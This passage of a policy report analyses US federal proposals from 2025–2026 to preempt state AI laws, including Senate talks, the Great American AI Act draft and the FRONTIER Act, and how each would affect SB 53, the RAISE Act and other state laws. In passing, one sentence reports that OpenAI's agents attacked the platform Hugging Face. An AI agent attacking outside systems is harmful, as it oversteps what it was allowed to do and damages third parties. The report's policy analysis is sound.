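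California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be most at risk, because both deal with the dangers of frontier models. Colorado's rules on automated decisions fall outside both preempted categories. This made the draft much narrower than the moratorium, but the duty of care and the end of Section 230 would have burdened the technology companies that wanted preemption.

The White House was negotiating with Blackburn in June, but her conflict with Cruz continued. On September 30, Cruz single-handedly blocked her bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which retold a Politico report. Preemption supporters were therefore still divided over one of the issues that had broken up the 2025 deal.

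### The negotiations of September 2026

By then, Cruz was working on a different bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes aides as saying it built on an AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might still hold one.

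The negotiators published no text. The known terms come mostly from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters, and all of them were still under negotiation. On September 11, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described three main parts:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
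- The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

Three days later, Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a second Reuters story, gave more details. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

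On these terms, preemption would cover less than the 2025 moratorium and come with much more federal regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would again be the most exposed, though how much of either law survived would depend on which risks the bill named. California's chatbot law and Colorado's rules on automated decisions would probably stand. Because the bill would regulate developers directly, it would be easier to defend under *Murphy* than a bare ban on state regulation.

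A federal power to stop a model's release would go further than the disclosure and reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That weakens the earlier complaint that Congress wanted to remove state laws without replacing them. Cantwell was not part of the three senators' negotiations in mid-September, though she had given feedback. According to Roll Call, she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, while Republicans emphasized the industry's role in setting any standard.

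President Trump opposed any new rules. He called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies, which suggested that he would not sign the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. But Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. This reversed the politics of late 2025, when the White House pushed for preemption and Senate leaders were cautious. Trump still wanted a single national standard, but the Senate's version now included federal controls that he rejected.

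The talks slowed quickly. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell had raised concerns, although the bill remained the most likely route to action that year. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters on September 15 that he did not see a proposal far enough along to get a vote.

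By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar told them the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

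Cantwell then released her own framework on October 7, with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Federal testing is prominent in it, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

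### Cruz's position after the election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 seats in the House. When they take control in January 2027, Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair and with it the power to schedule a markup. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him.

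Cruz could still hold a markup before then, but the negotiators had reached no public agreement on the bill by December 5 and would have little time to get it through both chambers. Senate Democrats are already debating how to pass AI rules quickly in the next Congress, and one senator has proposed a select committee for that purpose, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

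Cruz will keep some influence in the minority. With 56 seats, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to end debate on most bills, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Cruz and other Republicans could ask for preemption in return for their support. But any deal would probably have to satisfy Cantwell, who has opposed preemption without strong federal standards.

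## The House drafts, from a temporary ban to the FRONTIER Act

House proposals to override state AI laws became narrower. In September 2025 a Republican proposed a five-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules for companies. By July 2026 members of both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules on catastrophic risks from AI with federal rules. In November its Democratic co-author proposed letting states keep stricter rules. The House had passed none of these proposals by December 5, 2026.

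### Baumgartner's five-year ban

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on September 16, 2025, as H.R. 5388. Its ban on state AI laws would last five years, half as long as the House ban of May 2025. The bill would require the president to write a national AI action plan within 30 days of enactment, but it would impose no new duties on AI companies.

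It is unclear how far the ban would reach. *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, describes a moratorium on "new" state and local mandates that would preserve "basic consumer protection laws". The bill-tracking site BillTrack50 describes a broader ban, under which states could not enforce laws that restrict AI models and systems in interstate commerce. That would cover existing laws. Its summary lists exceptions for laws that make AI easier to deploy and laws that impose no substantive requirements beyond federal guidelines.

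Because the bill would not regulate companies, it would face the same objection under *Murphy* as the 2025 moratorium. Legisletter's *H.R. 5388* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the bill as of April 2026, and its last recorded action was a referral to a subcommittee in December 2025.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to the legal research group LawAI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its cyber capabilities had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

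Section 121 of the draft would preempt state and local laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their rules on how people use or deploy AI. They would also keep common-law remedies, which let injured people sue under court-made rules such as negligence. The preemption would expire after three years.

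In return, the draft offered federal rules for frontier models:

- Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- Outside organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would check whether those developers followed their plans and whether the plans were adequate.
- Frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. They would report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
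- AI companies could not retaliate against workers who reported violations of federal AI law.

Violations of the transparency rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue alongside the federal government.

The federal rules covered fewer companies than the preemption did. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, named two California laws that the draft would affect. Trahan's office argued that the first, the training-data law AB 2013, burdens startups and open-source developers as much as the largest laboratories, and that the draft would concentrate reporting on frontier developers. The second, SB 942, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would replace part of SB 942 with voluntary standards written by the National Institute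 of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The effect on state frontier AI laws was less certain. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt the laws of California and New York and a similar measure that Illinois had just passed, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the Illinois measure would survive. DLA Piper's reading fits the official summary better, since these laws specifically target the companies that develop the most powerful models.

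### Objections to the June draft

Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That week, ARI, the advocacy group that had fought the defense-bill ban, had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

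Critics mostly accepted the need for federal safety rules but thought the states would give up too much in exchange for those in the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

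Charlie Bullock made a similar argument in a July commentary for LawAI. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping. For example, the draft's new safety duties would not make up for losing AB 2013 and SB 942, because neither law is mainly about catastrophic risk.

The draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, replied in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the country needed one set of rules. They credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that the risks of AI do not stop at state lines. That argument does not explain why Congress should displace a disclosure law without passing a federal equivalent.

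The three-year limit was a concession to the states, but according to DLA Piper, the federal transparency and auditing rules would also expire after three years. If Congress did not renew them, states could enforce their own laws again, but a state without a frontier law would have to pass one to replace the federal protections.

Trahan was willing to revise the draft. On June 9 she told reporters that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

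### The FRONTIER Act's federal rules

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting.

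The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Their duties increase with their size, which the bill measures over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
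| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a risk plan, pay for a yearly outside audit, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

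The licensed organization would judge a company's plan by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, while the yearly audit would check only whether the company had followed its plan.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could challenge it in federal court. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit addressed another of Bullock's concerns, the government's use of legally questionable powers against AI companies without due process.

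The 72-hour deadline matches New York's and is shorter than the 15 days in the June draft, but the bill dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the draft but gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group still objected to the preemption.

### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

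- Disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, including the results of safety tests.
- Outside audits and verification of that work, including any requirement to get certified or registered before releasing a model.
- Reports to government about safety and security incidents.

States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers for violating most of the federal rules. A suit by the U.S. attorney general would take priority over theirs.

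Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws than section 121 of the June draft. Unlike section 121, it has no sunset, so it would remain in effect until Congress changed the law.

The bill does not define "new," which could cause disputes. A court would probably read the word as meaning additional to the federal duties, because section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws. But a state might argue that only laws passed after the bill are new, so that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could stay in force.

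The FRONTIER Act would free some companies from a state requirement without subjecting them to the federal one. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has trained a frontier model, but has spent only $800 million on AI development in three years. New York's law would require it to publish a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, New York could no longer enforce that requirement, and the company would have no federal duty to publish a framework because its spending falls short of the $1 billion threshold. It would still have to publish model reports and report incidents.

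The bill would also leave a gap between the start of preemption and the start of some federal requirements. Section 9 does not delay preemption, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their risk plans. Outside assessments of very large developers would start later still, because the government would first have to license organizations to make them. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

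The three areas also leave out some stronger forms of regulation. A state law prohibiting the release of unreasonably dangerous models would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so on a literal reading the bill might let a state ban a dangerous model but not require its developer to describe the danger. A developer could argue that such a ban conflicted with the commerce secretary's emergency powers, but the bill makes those powers exclusive only within the federal government.

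### Models below the computing threshold

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model counts computing for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. Some of the most capable models may still fall below it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

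States could probably still require disclosure and audits for smaller models. The disclosure and auditing areas in section 9 cover "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks arising from a frontier model. A risk from a smaller model therefore doesn't qualify, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Section 9 is less clear about incident reporting. That part covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Its heading refers to "Frontier AI", which would help a state argue for a narrower reading. But if a court followed the wording of the provision, states could not require incident reports about smaller models, and no federal rule would require them either.

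The problem could grow as training becomes more efficient. The bill requires the Commerce Department to review the threshold every two years and take such advances into account, but the department could only raise it, and lowering it would require another act of Congress. States could act sooner, but New York's law uses the same 10^26 threshold, so the state would have to amend it to reach smaller models.

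### The revisions of November 19, 2026

The FRONTIER Act had a better start than Baumgartner's bill. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, had backed the June draft so that it could become "a better bill", and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes him as saying that the process had worked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass and that the president would sign.

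House leaders were slow to advance AI legislation. On September 16, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged them to advance it, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

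On November 19, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. The update would make the federal standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. The SAFE AI Act, another bill outlined the same day, would also keep stronger state laws in place.

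A floor would remove most of the objections to preemption, but also the main benefit for companies, which would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones. In July, Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear national standard". It is not clear whether Obernolte supports the change. The July bill will lapse in January 2027, so its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, with or without the floor.

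### Four state laws under each proposal

The table shows what would probably happen to four of the state laws at issue. Colorado's entry refers to the law that replaced its 2024 act, and SB 243 is California's law on companion chatbots.

| State law | Baumgartner's bill | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier safety) | Unenforceable for five years | Unenforceable for three years | Mostly unenforceable, with no end date | Stricter duties survive |
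| AB 2013 (training data) | Unenforceable for five years | Unenforceable for three years | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado (automated decisions) | Unenforceable for five years | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| SB 243 (chatbots and children) | Uncertain | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Baumgartner's bill would have the broadest effect because its ban covers AI systems as well as the models inside them. Colorado's notices and human reviews are substantive requirements on such systems. SB 243 is harder to classify because, although it imposes duties specifically on AI, California could argue that protecting children from chatbots is basic consumer protection.

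The June draft would preempt AB 2013, which regulates developers, but not Colorado's law or SB 243, which regulate how companies use AI. The FRONTIER Act would leave AB 2013 in force, since the training data summary that law requires does not generally concern catastrophic risk. The bill would also leave SB 243 in force, because it does not cover chatbot safety and has an exception for laws protecting minors.

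The FRONTIER Act would largely displace only one of the four, SB 53, and would replace much of it with federal rules. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains that SB 53 covers risks that could cause more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same thresholds and adds yearly audits. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. Unlike the November proposals, though, the FRONTIER Act would prevent California from tightening its disclosure rules if the federal ones proved too weak.
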